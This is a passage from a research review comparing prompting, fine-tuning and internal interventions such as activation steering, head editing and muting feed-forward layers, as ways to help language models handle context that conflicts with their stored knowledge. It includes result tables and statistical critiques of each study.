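|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous questions | 2.1 / 0.0 | 21.5 / 34.4 | 13.9 / 0.5 | 35.4 / 48.3 |
| Same passage with a name swapped | 10.2 / 0.0 | 76.4 / 77.6 | 68.7 / 50.0 | 61.0 / 58.5 |
| Swapped name and paraphrased passage | 7.3 / 0.0 | 56.0 / 59.0 | 47.6 / 35.0 | 54.0 / 40.0 |
| Several facts needed | 27.6 / 0.0 | 36.1 / 8.9 | 25.0 / 11.6 | 90.0 / 67.3 |
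| Several facts needed, with distracting documents | 16.8 / 0.0 | 9.3 / 0.1 | 12.6 / 0.2 | 17.3 / 2.0 |

Neither method was better on every test. Fine-tuning was far better on questions that needed several facts, but prompting with three demonstrations produced more accurate citations on the swapped-name passages in all four models that the researchers fine-tuned. On the ambiguous questions, only Llama 2 7B of the four cited more accurately after fine-tuning. The percentages for this test are consistent with a set of only 93 questions, so a difference of five points is about five questions.

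Zero-shot chain-of-thought scored 0 percent on citations in every test that included it, but these scores are weak evidence about reasoning. The prompt added "Let's think step by step" but contained no request for sources. The scoring program looked for a fixed phrase beginning "According to Document", which appeared in the demonstrations but not in the zero-shot prompt. The plain prompt without examples also scored zero, for the same reason. Shaier and colleagues name the missing request as a possible cause.

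Chain-of-thought prompting still did poorly on a measure that needed no special format. On the ambiguous questions, the share of Llama 2 70B's responses with at least one correct answer fell from 54.8 to 38.7 percent. The share also fell in three of the other four models and stayed the same in Falcon 7B.

Adding reasoning to the demonstrations usually lowered scores too. In the published prompt, each example has a field labelled "Reasoning", but the real question ends with the label "Answer". The prompt also omits the warning that documents may conflict, which the plain demonstrations included. These two features of the prompt could account for some of the loss in citation accuracy.

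With five demonstrations, accuracy on the swapped-name passages fell to 0.1 percent because the examples filled the models' context window and the software cut off the actual question. Current models accept far longer prompts, so this limit on demonstrations has mostly disappeared.

When the documents did not conflict, fine-tuning lowered the share of correct answers by 12 to 30 points in the four models, with an average of 22, while three demonstrations lowered it by an average of 2.5. The training data contained only conflicts, and Shaier and colleagues suggest mixing in ordinary questions. They conclude that demonstrations with a warning about conflicts are the best method overall.

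### One example against several hundred on real search results

*Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2024) used contradictions that occur naturally on the web. For example, a search for the release date of Kendrick Lamar's first album returned pages suggesting 2003, 2011 and the end of the 2010s. The researchers collected up to ten Google results for each question, and human annotators found conflicting answers for about a quarter of the questions. The annotators also chose the correct answer and explained their choice in a sentence.

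The team compared putting one example in the prompt with LoRA fine-tuning on Phi-3-Medium, Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning used 697 questions across the training and validation sets. The table gives percentages for the roughly 200 test questions with conflicting results. An exact match requires the same words as the reference answer, while word overlap gives partial credit.

| What the model had to do | Exact match, one example | Exact match, fine-tuning | Word overlap, one example | Word overlap, fine-tuning |
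|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from the results | 42.5 | 44.4 | 56.7 | 56.2 |
| Take a majority vote | 44.9 | 44.4 | 58.3 | 57.3 |
| Find the false results first | 44.0 | 38.2 | 58.4 | 50.0 |
| Explain, then answer | 43.5 | 47.3 | 59.6 | 59.6 |

Fine-tuning on explanations gave the best exact-match score, but its lead over one example with an explanation was only 3.9 points, or about eight questions. With 207 questions and accuracy near 45 percent, the standard error of a single score is

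$$\sqrt{\frac{0.45 \times 0.55}{207}} \approx 0.035$$

or 3.5 points, so chance could easily produce a difference of this size. Word overlap did not improve at all, which suggests that fine-tuning mainly taught the model to phrase answers as the annotators did. The gains that the paper emphasises, 2.9 points in exact match and 3.4 in overlap, compare two fine-tuned models with each other and don't show an advantage over prompting.

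With one example in the prompt, having the model explain itself raised exact match on the conflicting questions from 35.8 to 40.1 percent in Claude 3 Sonnet but lowered it from 42.5 to 38.7 percent in GPT-4o mini. The fine-tuned Phi-3 scored about the same over all test questions whether it explained first (54.7 percent) or answered first (53.8 percent). An explanation that comes after the answer can't guide it, so most of the benefit in Phi-3 probably came from training on explanations and not from reasoning at the time of the question.

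Liu and colleagues then tested the same models on 3,610 questions from another dataset, after swapping names in some of its search results.

| Share of results altered | No example | One example | Fine-tuned to answer | Fine-tuned to explain and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15.6 | 30.3 | 34.2 | 37.3 |
| 25% | 14.5 | 28.6 | 32.3 | 35.8 |
| 50% | 13.2 | 25.9 | 29.7 | 33.2 |

Here fine-tuning had a clearer advantage in exact match, but the advantage was nearly the same when no results were altered. Altering half of the results lowered the score of the model with one example by 4.3 points and that of the best fine-tuned model by 4.1. Fine-tuning had therefore made the model better at the task in general, but hardly any better at handling false results. The one-example prompt in this test didn't ask for an explanation, so it was not the strongest available prompt.

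More recent work confirms that conflicts within the context remain difficult. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 5,781 samples, covering reasoning and summaries, and found that they still fell short. In *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026), which combines text with a database of linked facts, Qwen3-8B's word-overlap score was 86.0 percent when the evidence agreed, but fell to 76.2 percent under one kind of conflict and 21.9 percent under another. The difficulty of a conflict can evidently affect scores far more than the choice of remedy did in the Phi-3 experiment, where the remedies differed by only a few points.

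### When the user and the database disagree

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!*, studied a search system that receives one passage from the user and another from its database. (This is a different team from the one behind FakeContext-Bench.) One passage was true and the other contained a false answer. The researchers measured how often models answered wrongly when the user supplied the false passage, and how often when the database did. They call the difference authority bias:

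$$B = \left| R_{\text{user}} - R_{\text{database}} \right|$$

Here $R$ is the error rate when that source supplies the false passage. All six models made more errors when the user was wrong. The paper reports that changing the order of the two sources had no significant effect, but its figures suggest otherwise. The table gives error rates in percent and the bias in percentage points.

| Model | Database wrong | User wrong | Bias, database passage first | Bias, user passage first |
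|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 5.4 | 11.6 | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| Gemma | 10.5 | 24.6 | 14.1 | 12.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7.9 | 24.1 | 16.2 | 12.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 7.2 | 16.1 | 8.9 | 5.0 |
| Mistral | 2.5 | 19.8 | 17.3 | 11.4 |
| Vicuna | 9.7 | 32.8 | 23.1 | 1.5 |

The two error rates come from prompts with the database passage first. Putting the user's passage first reduced the bias in every model and nearly removed it in Vicuna. Some of the apparent bias toward the user's passage therefore seems to be a preference for whichever passage comes last.

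Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B with LoRA on about 900 examples reduced the bias when the false answer was an odd alias or plainly the wrong kind of thing, such as a day of the week in place of a vehicle. It did not reduce the bias enough when the false answer was plausible and of the right kind, which is the case that matters most.

The chain-of-thought prompt instructed the model to decide which source was more credible and then answer from it. Models became less likely to accept a false passage from the user but more likely to accept one from the database. The prompt shifted their reliance from one source to the other without making them better at detecting falsehoods. It was also a poor test of reasoning, since it told the model to "think step by step" but limited the answer to one choice and one name.

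In a separate test, the researchers asked five of the models only which passage was more credible. Most scored close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Mistral reached 73.8 percent when the passages had no labels, but only 57.5 percent when labels showed which one came from the user. Li and colleagues infer that the models can't identify the false passage by themselves.

That conclusion is too strong, because Llama 2 7B picked the credible passage about half the time but answered at least three quarters of the questions correctly in the main test, whichever source was wrong. If the passages in the two tests were comparable, the credibility question missed some of the model's ability to find the right answer.

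An outside fact-check worked best. The system looked for sentences that contradicted each other, split them into single claims and searched Google for those claims. It then added a reliability score for each source to the prompt. On plausible false answers, this lowered Llama 3 8B's bias from 15.4 to 5.3 points. The check took about 4.3 seconds per question, compared with 0.4 for the chain-of-thought prompt.

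This method had information that the other two lacked. The questions came from Wikipedia articles, so a Google search should usually find the correct answer, while a retrained or reasoning model had only the two passages and its memory. The result favors searching over both remedies, at least for facts that are easy to find online. Claims in a private company document would be much harder to check this way.

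### The five comparisons together

| Study | Models | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Result | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minder and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, with checks on Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B | 10 demonstrations | 2,048 examples | About 88 against 90 percent on familiar questions; fine-tuning better on two-step ones | One-word answers, so no written reasoning |
| Yamin and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-5, Llama 3.1 8B | Direct or step-by-step, no demonstrations | 160 examples with reasoning | Fine-tuning much better on new facts; all near chance on contradictions | Fine-tuning also taught written reasoning |
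| Shaier and colleagues | Llama 2, MPT 7B, Falcon 7B | 1 to 5 demonstrations, or step-by-step | Up to 1,000 steps of 4 examples | Mixed; fine-tuning better on several facts, worse without conflicts | Zero-shot prompts never requested citations |
| Liu and colleagues | Phi-3-Medium | 1 example | About 700 examples | 43.5 against 47.3 percent exact match on conflicts | The gain may be chance or phrasing |
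| Li and colleagues | Llama 2 7B for fine-tuning, with other models for prompting | Step-by-step, no demonstrations | About 900 examples | Neither worked well; an outside fact-check did | The fact-check had extra information |

### Method, number of examples or matching data

Every study gave fine-tuning more examples than prompting. The smallest difference was 160 examples against none, and the largest was several thousand against a handful. When fine-tuning did better, the results therefore can't fully separate the effect of the method from the effect of the extra data.

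Extra examples seem to add little when the test questions resemble the demonstrations. In the experiment by Minder and colleagues, ten demonstrations scored within two points of training on 2,048 examples when the questions were familiar. Liu and colleagues got eight more correct answers with about 700 examples than with a single demonstration. On the swapped-name passages, three demonstrations beat a training run on passages of the same kind.

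Fine-tuning's largest win is better explained by the match between the training data and the test questions. Fine-tuning raised Llama 2 7B's citation accuracy to 67.3 percent on questions that needed several facts, and the training questions had the same form. Accuracy fell to 2.0 percent when the researchers added distracting documents, which the training data had not contained. Some of that fall was unavoidable, because more documents make citation harder for any model. But a model that had learned a general skill should have kept more of its advantage. The 22-point average loss on questions without conflicts also suggests that the training taught a narrow habit.

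Newer results are consistent with this. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) fine-tuned five sizes of Qwen3 on questions about health, economics, law and psychology, with varying amounts of supporting context. Training with more context raised accuracy when the test also supplied helpful context, but generally made models less robust when the context was missing or wrong. J-ICL's gains in resistance also came almost entirely from its training data rather than from how it paired the examples.

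The exception is the two-step questions, where fine-tuning kept most of its benefit even though its training data contained only single-step questions. The method itself may explain this, since changing the weights could make the choice between sources more robust than ten examples in the prompt can. But fine-tuning also used 2,048 examples, which rule out far more wrong guesses about the task than ten do. In Mistral, the benefit of fine-tuning carried over much less well.

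To separate these explanations, researchers could use the same few hundred examples as demonstrations in a prompt and then as training data, since current models accept prompts long enough to hold them. They would need to test both versions on familiar questions, questions of a new form and questions with no conflict. If fine-tuning still did better on the new forms, its advantage would come from the method itself, but if its lead disappeared, the earlier advantage would have come from the extra examples.

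## Measurements inside models and in small models trained from scratch

A model misled by its context may have no internal means of choosing between that context and its parametric knowledge, in which case better wording won't help, or it may have the means but the prompt fails to trigger it. Researchers can't tell which from scores on the model's answers, so they have measured and edited the activations of existing models. They have also trained small models from scratch, which lets them control what the models learn.

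### Activation patching

Llama 3.1 8B processes a prompt in 32 successive layers. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to these numbers. They mean little to a human reader, but researchers can test their effect with activation patching, which means copying some of them from one run of the model into another and seeing whether the answer changes.

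Minder and colleagues tested their fine-tuned Llama on pairs of prompts that differed only in the instruction. Both prompts gave London as the capital of France and asked for the capital, but the first told the model to ignore the context and the second told it to use only the context. The researchers copied activations at the last token of the prompt from the first run into the second. If the answer changes from "London" to "Paris", the copied activations must carry something that affects the choice.

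Copying the outputs of the attention components in layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer in either direction. But when the researchers decoded the intermediate layers, the context's answer stayed improbable until after layer 24, so layers 12 to 16 seem to carry the instruction rather than the answer. Other pairs kept the same instruction but changed the question or the false capital. The two kinds of answer entered at partly different layers, but layer 24 was important for both. Minder and colleagues infer that the model represents which source to use by about layer 16, and that later layers then bring in the matching answer.

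### A direction for context or memory

They then looked for a single direction in the layer 16 activations that carries this choice. Let $h_t$ be the residual stream at the last token in the run they want to change, $h_s$ the same list of numbers in the run with the opposite instruction, and $u$ a direction of length one. The product $u^\top h$ measures how far a set of activations lies along that direction. The edit replaces this one value and leaves the rest alone:

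$$\tilde{h}_t = h_t - (u^\top h_t)\,u + (u^\top h_s)\,u$$

To learn $u$, the researchers froze the model and adjusted the direction until this replacement made the first run produce the second run's answer. They used only questions that the fine-tuned model already answered correctly under both instructions.

Once they had the direction, they removed the instruction from the prompt and set the value to a constant $c$:

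$$\tilde{h} = h - (u^\top h)\,u + c\,u$$

A setting of 6 steers Llama toward the context, and −6 steers it toward its parametric knowledge. If a prompt produces a value of 2, steering toward "Paris" with a setting of −6 moves the activations by 8 units along $u$ and changes nothing else.

With no instruction in the prompt, steering gave the fine-tuned model a pair accuracy of 83 percent, compared with 95 percent for written instructions without steering. Steering raised the ordinary instruct model, which had no training on the task, to 73 percent, far above its score with written instructions. The base model also did much better with steering if the prompt contained ten demonstrations. Without them it scored zero even with steering, so steering can't make up for a model's inability to do the task at all.

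### A control that prompts fail to set

The 73 percent suggests that the untuned model could already answer from either source, and that a written instruction often fails to set the internal value that selects one. Minder and colleagues also measured how far apart the two instructions pushed this value in different versions of Llama. That separation correlated with pair accuracy at 0.908. Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B had their own directions, with correlations above 0.87.

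A correlation across versions of one model doesn't establish a cause, but the steering results make a causal reading more plausible. That reading would also explain why ten demonstrations worked almost as well as fine-tuning on 2,048 examples when the questions were familiar. If both remedies mainly teach the model to set a control it already has, ten examples may be enough.

However, the person doing the steering decides which source is right. Someone who knows that the question is about the real capital sets the value to −6, and the model answers accordingly. The experiment doesn't show that the model can determine without steering whether a passage about wages in 1998 answers a question about 1997. Minder and colleagues leave automatic choice of the source to future work.

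Like fine-tuning, steering worked best when the model could copy the answer from the context instead of working it out from a changed number. Steering seems to select between answers that are already available, but reasoning from a false premise requires more than that.

### Whether unedited models use the same directions

Changing a model's activations along a direction can change its answer even if the model doesn't normally use that direction to choose. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, tested whether models use such directions by swapping values that occur naturally. They learned the directions from prompts in which the context and parametric knowledge agreed. Then, with the two sources in conflict, they swapped the values between matched prompts that gave the context high or low authority. The swaps reproduced 30 to 68 percent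 of the shift in source choice across Qwen, Llama and OLMo models, while matched control swaps reproduced almost none. The models therefore use these directions, but the directions usually explain only part of the choice.

Directions transferred poorly between tasks. A direction learned on another task closed 9 percent of the gap between high and low authority, compared with 57 percent for one learned on the task itself. In a separate experiment, Shih and colleagues kept a task's own direction and took only the values from another task, which closed 68 percent. The values seem to transfer much better than the direction.

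This is hard to reconcile with the idea of one universal control. The direction that Minder and colleagues learned from simple facts also steered answers on two-step questions and arithmetic. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) likewise found a single direction that steered models toward either source and transferred between kinds of conflict. The results may differ because a strong artificial push works even where a model's natural variation along the direction has little effect. The experiments also differed, with Minder and colleagues varying an explicit instruction and Shih and colleagues varying authority.

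*Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* describes its direction as a useful control but not a complete mechanism. The gains were often smaller on complex tasks, where they depended on what each model could already do. The paper's tests covered only a choice between two sources, so they may miss answers that hedge or combine both.

### Attention heads with two roles

Earlier researchers had sorted attention heads into "context heads" and "memory heads", each supposed to support one source. If that were right, disabling one group would be a simple way to favor the other. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that a head's role depends on the prompt. (None of the three belongs to the team behind FakeContext-Bench.)

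Researchers disabled attention heads in a small Gemma model while it answered questions about capital cities. When the context was a one-sentence contradiction, disabling any one of the four most influential heads raised the probability of the context's answer by 0.11 to 0.18. When the context was a fluent passage, disabling two of those heads individually lowered that probability by 0.13 and 0.17.

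Useful edits could also interfere with each other. With a fluent passage, the model gave the real capital a probability of 0.03. Disabling the single best head raised this to 0.12, and disabling the best three raised it to 0.24. With ten heads disabled it fell to 0.14, although each of the ten had helped when disabled alone. This is probably because disabling an early head changes the input to later heads, and therefore their roles.

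The researchers' method, Just Run Twice (JuICE), tries to avoid this problem. The first run records the outputs of a few chosen heads. The second run adds scaled copies of those outputs, so the edits rely on measurements from an unedited run. The table gives the percentage of questions that two models answered with the real fact, averaged over six kinds of fact. The models were prompted to answer only from their own memory.

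| Model | Method | No conflict | One false sentence | Fluent false passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | None | 78.1 | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| Gemma 2B | Prompt | 78.1 | 29.6 | 10.5 |
| Gemma 2B | JuICE | 79.1 | 75.3 | 73.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | None | 82.5 | 25.9 | 0.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | Prompt | 82.5 | 55.0 | 19.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | JuICE | 82.2 | 82.5 | 83.0 |

After a fluent passage, the unedited models almost never gave the real fact. With the edit, they gave it about as often as they did without any conflict. The models still had the knowledge, but neither the original prompt nor the added instruction got them to use it. This is the best evidence in these studies that poor resistance to misleading context can come from failing to use knowledge rather than lacking it. The researchers chose the heads using only facts about capitals, yet the edit also worked for facts about authors, athletes and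 companies.

The comparison puts prompting at a disadvantage, though. All the models were base models, and a current chat model would probably respond better to an instruction. The researchers also chose the direction of the edit, as with the ±6 setting, and a model set to favor its memory would reject a true correction as readily as a false passage.

Li, Chen and Tong explain the double role of heads with a simplified model of two layers, which learns two tasks. One is recalling a fact about a subject, and the other is copying the token that followed an earlier appearance of the same word. A single attention head in the second layer can serve both, and the researchers prove that ordinary training can produce such a head under simplifying assumptions. If a prompt contains cues for both tasks, the model gives the remembered answer when

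$$e^{C_1} C_3 < e^{C_2} C_4$$

and the copied one otherwise. $C_1$ and $C_2$ set how strongly the head attends to the copied token and to the subject of the fact, while $C_3$ and $C_4$ set how strongly it then promotes each answer. The training tasks never conflict with each other, so training has no reason to make either side larger in the cases where they would. The outcome of a knowledge conflict is then a by-product of how well the model learned each task.

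The same model shows why disabling heads can be counterproductive. Without the first layer's head, the second head switches from copying to recalling. A method that has already labelled the second head a context head will disable it too, removing the recall that the method was meant to preserve.

### Feed-forward layers and remembered answers

Each layer also has a feed-forward part, which processes every token separately and holds much of what the model has memorised. *ParamMute* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured the share of active neurons in each of these parts in Llama 3 8B. In a narrow band of middle-to-late layers, the share was higher when the model's remembered answer contradicted an accurate passage than when it agreed with the passage. The pattern also appeared in Qwen2.5 32B and Llama 3 70B, typically between 60 and 85 percent of the way through the model.

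The researchers interpret this activity as a sign that the model is ignoring its context. However, they collected the answers without showing the model any passage, and labeled them only by whether they disagreed with the passage. Because the passages were accurate, the answers that disagreed were also wrong, so some of the extra activity may reflect incorrect recall.

Huang and colleagues got better evidence from an intervention. When they turned these layers down, the model became less likely to produce answers that contradicted the passage. The effect on answers that agreed with the passage is unclear, because the paper reports in one place that they became more likely and in another that they became slightly less likely.

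The full ParamMute method switches off the feed-forward parts of eight layers and then trains the model to rely on passages. The table averages results over six question sets in which the passage is right and the model's memory is wrong. The prompt in the second row combines the "Bob's opinion" wording of Zhou and colleagues with an instruction.

| Method | Gave the passage's answer (%) | Gave the remembered answer (%) |
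|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4 | 10.9 |
| Opinion and instruction prompt | 55.6 | 7.9 |
| Switching layers off | 68.6 | 6.3 |
| Training | 69.5 | 7.0 |
| Both | 69.5 | 6.2 |

Switching the layers off achieved most of the improvement without any training, which suggests that the model could already use the passages but its memory was interfering. Combining this with training improved the scores by less than a point, so the two interventions seem to fix largely the same errors.

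The prompt reduced remembered answers too, but it lowered the share of correct answers by almost 8 points. On questions with altered facts, the share of answers that followed the passage rose from 26.2 to 66.2 percent with the prompt. A rewording that helps with artificial contradictions may therefore hurt with real documents.

The choice of which layers to switch off mattered only moderately. When the researchers switched off random feed-forward layers and then trained the model, it gave the passage's answer 67.7 percent of the time. Switching off ten or more of the selected layers sharply reduced the model's use of context, so these layers do more than store facts.

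### Neurons that favor a false rule

Li and colleagues, who built FakeContext-Bench, looked for the neurons through which false demonstrations affect an answer. They ran the base version of Qwen3-4B on each prompt with and without its demonstrations. From the last third of the layers, they selected neurons that became more active with the demonstrations and pushed the output toward the false rule's answer. They chose the neurons using 486 of the false theories and tested them on 209 others.

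The researchers reset the selected neurons to the values they had without demonstrations, while keeping the demonstrations in the prompt. They then measured the margin between the logits (the model's raw scores for possible next tokens) of the correct answer and the false one. Resetting 5 neurons moved the margin toward the correct answer by 0.024, resetting 20 by 0.047 and resetting 50 by 0.069. Resetting random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect.

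A change of 0.069 is small. It multiplies the odds of the correct token against the false one by

$$e^{0.069} \approx 1.07$$

so a model that favored the false token by 72 to 28 would then favor it by about 71 to 29. Removing the demonstrations from the prompt, by contrast, raised the Reality Rate of the Qwen3 base models by about 30 points. The 50 neurons can account for only a little of that effect. Even the highest-ranked one changed in the same direction on only about 60 percent of the theories, when 50 percent is the lowest possible figure.

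Li and colleagues describe the pathway as only partly concentrated and accept that earlier layers may be involved. Their results suggest that switching off a few neurons is unlikely to fix the problem. The results also fit poorly with the idea of a single control, although in this experiment they did not look for a direction spread across many neurons, like the one Minder and colleagues found.

### Small transformers trained on an invented world

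Steering and patching can reveal abilities that a finished model has, but not how it acquired them. Commercial models have also had training that rewards factual answers, which might make them less likely to accept a false premise. Yamin and colleagues avoided this by training small transformers from scratch on a random network of invented entities. Each entity and relation was a single token, so the models learned no ordinary language.

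A basic fact links two entities by a relation, and two basic facts can combine into a third:

$$(e_1, r_1, e_2),\ (e_2, r_2, e_3) \;\Rightarrow\; (e_1, r_1, r_2, e_3)$$

In a real-world version, $e_1$ could be the Eiffel Tower, $e_2$ Paris and $e_3$ France. The models saw all the basic facts and some of the combined ones. Training continued until they could also work out combined facts they had never seen.

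The researchers then fine-tuned the models on questions that began with a false premise. The questions were split equally among three types, shown here with real-world equivalents.

| Where the premise applies | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| First step | If Paris were in Spain, what language would people speak there? | Spanish |
| Second step | If Paris were in Italy, which country would the Eiffel Tower be in? | Italy |
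| Nowhere | If New York were in Canada, which country would the Eiffel Tower be in? | France |

Fine-tuning first taught the models the shortcut of repeating the entity named at the end of the premise. This gives the right answer on the second type ("Italy") but wrong answers on the first ("Spain") and third ("Canada"). Accuracy on the second type rose quickly. The paper reports that it later fell, but refers to the graph for a different type, so it is unclear what happened later in training.

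The models never did well on questions with irrelevant premises, even though these made up a third of the training questions and required only knowledge the models already had. They had learned to use the premise but not to tell when it applied. Counterfactual demonstrations have a similar weakness when every example treats the passage's answer as correct. These models, however, had also been trained on cases where they should ignore the premise, and they still relied on it.

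To check whether fine-tuning in general damages stored knowledge, Yamin and colleagues also trained the models to answer ordinary two-step questions by writing out the intermediate entity first. The models reached 100 percent accuracy, so fine-tuning doesn't always make a model forget. But unlike the main task, this one had no premise and let the models write out their steps. The researchers didn't try written steps on the counterfactual questions, where they might have helped. For example, writing down that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris would show that a premise about Paris matters and one about New York doesn't.

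When the researchers mixed the same counterfactual questions into training from the start, rather than introducing them in fine-tuning, accuracy approached 100 percent even on the type that was hardest for the models. Marking these questions with a special token sped up learning but wasn't necessary. A small transformer can therefore learn to override a stored fact selectively, and the failure after fine-tuning came from how and when the researchers introduced the examples, not from a limit of the architecture.

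It is uncertain whether this holds for large language models. The invented world had only single changes and two-step questions, and Yamin and colleagues note that adding counterfactual data early can harm performance on factual tasks, but they give no figure. The fine-tuned small models also made the opposite error to GPT-4o and GPT-5. They relied too much on the premise, while the two commercial models had the most trouble with premises that contradicted their stored knowledge. Yamin and colleagues attribute the difference to the factuality training of commercial models. They did not test this explanation, which they could have done by giving the small transformers such training too.
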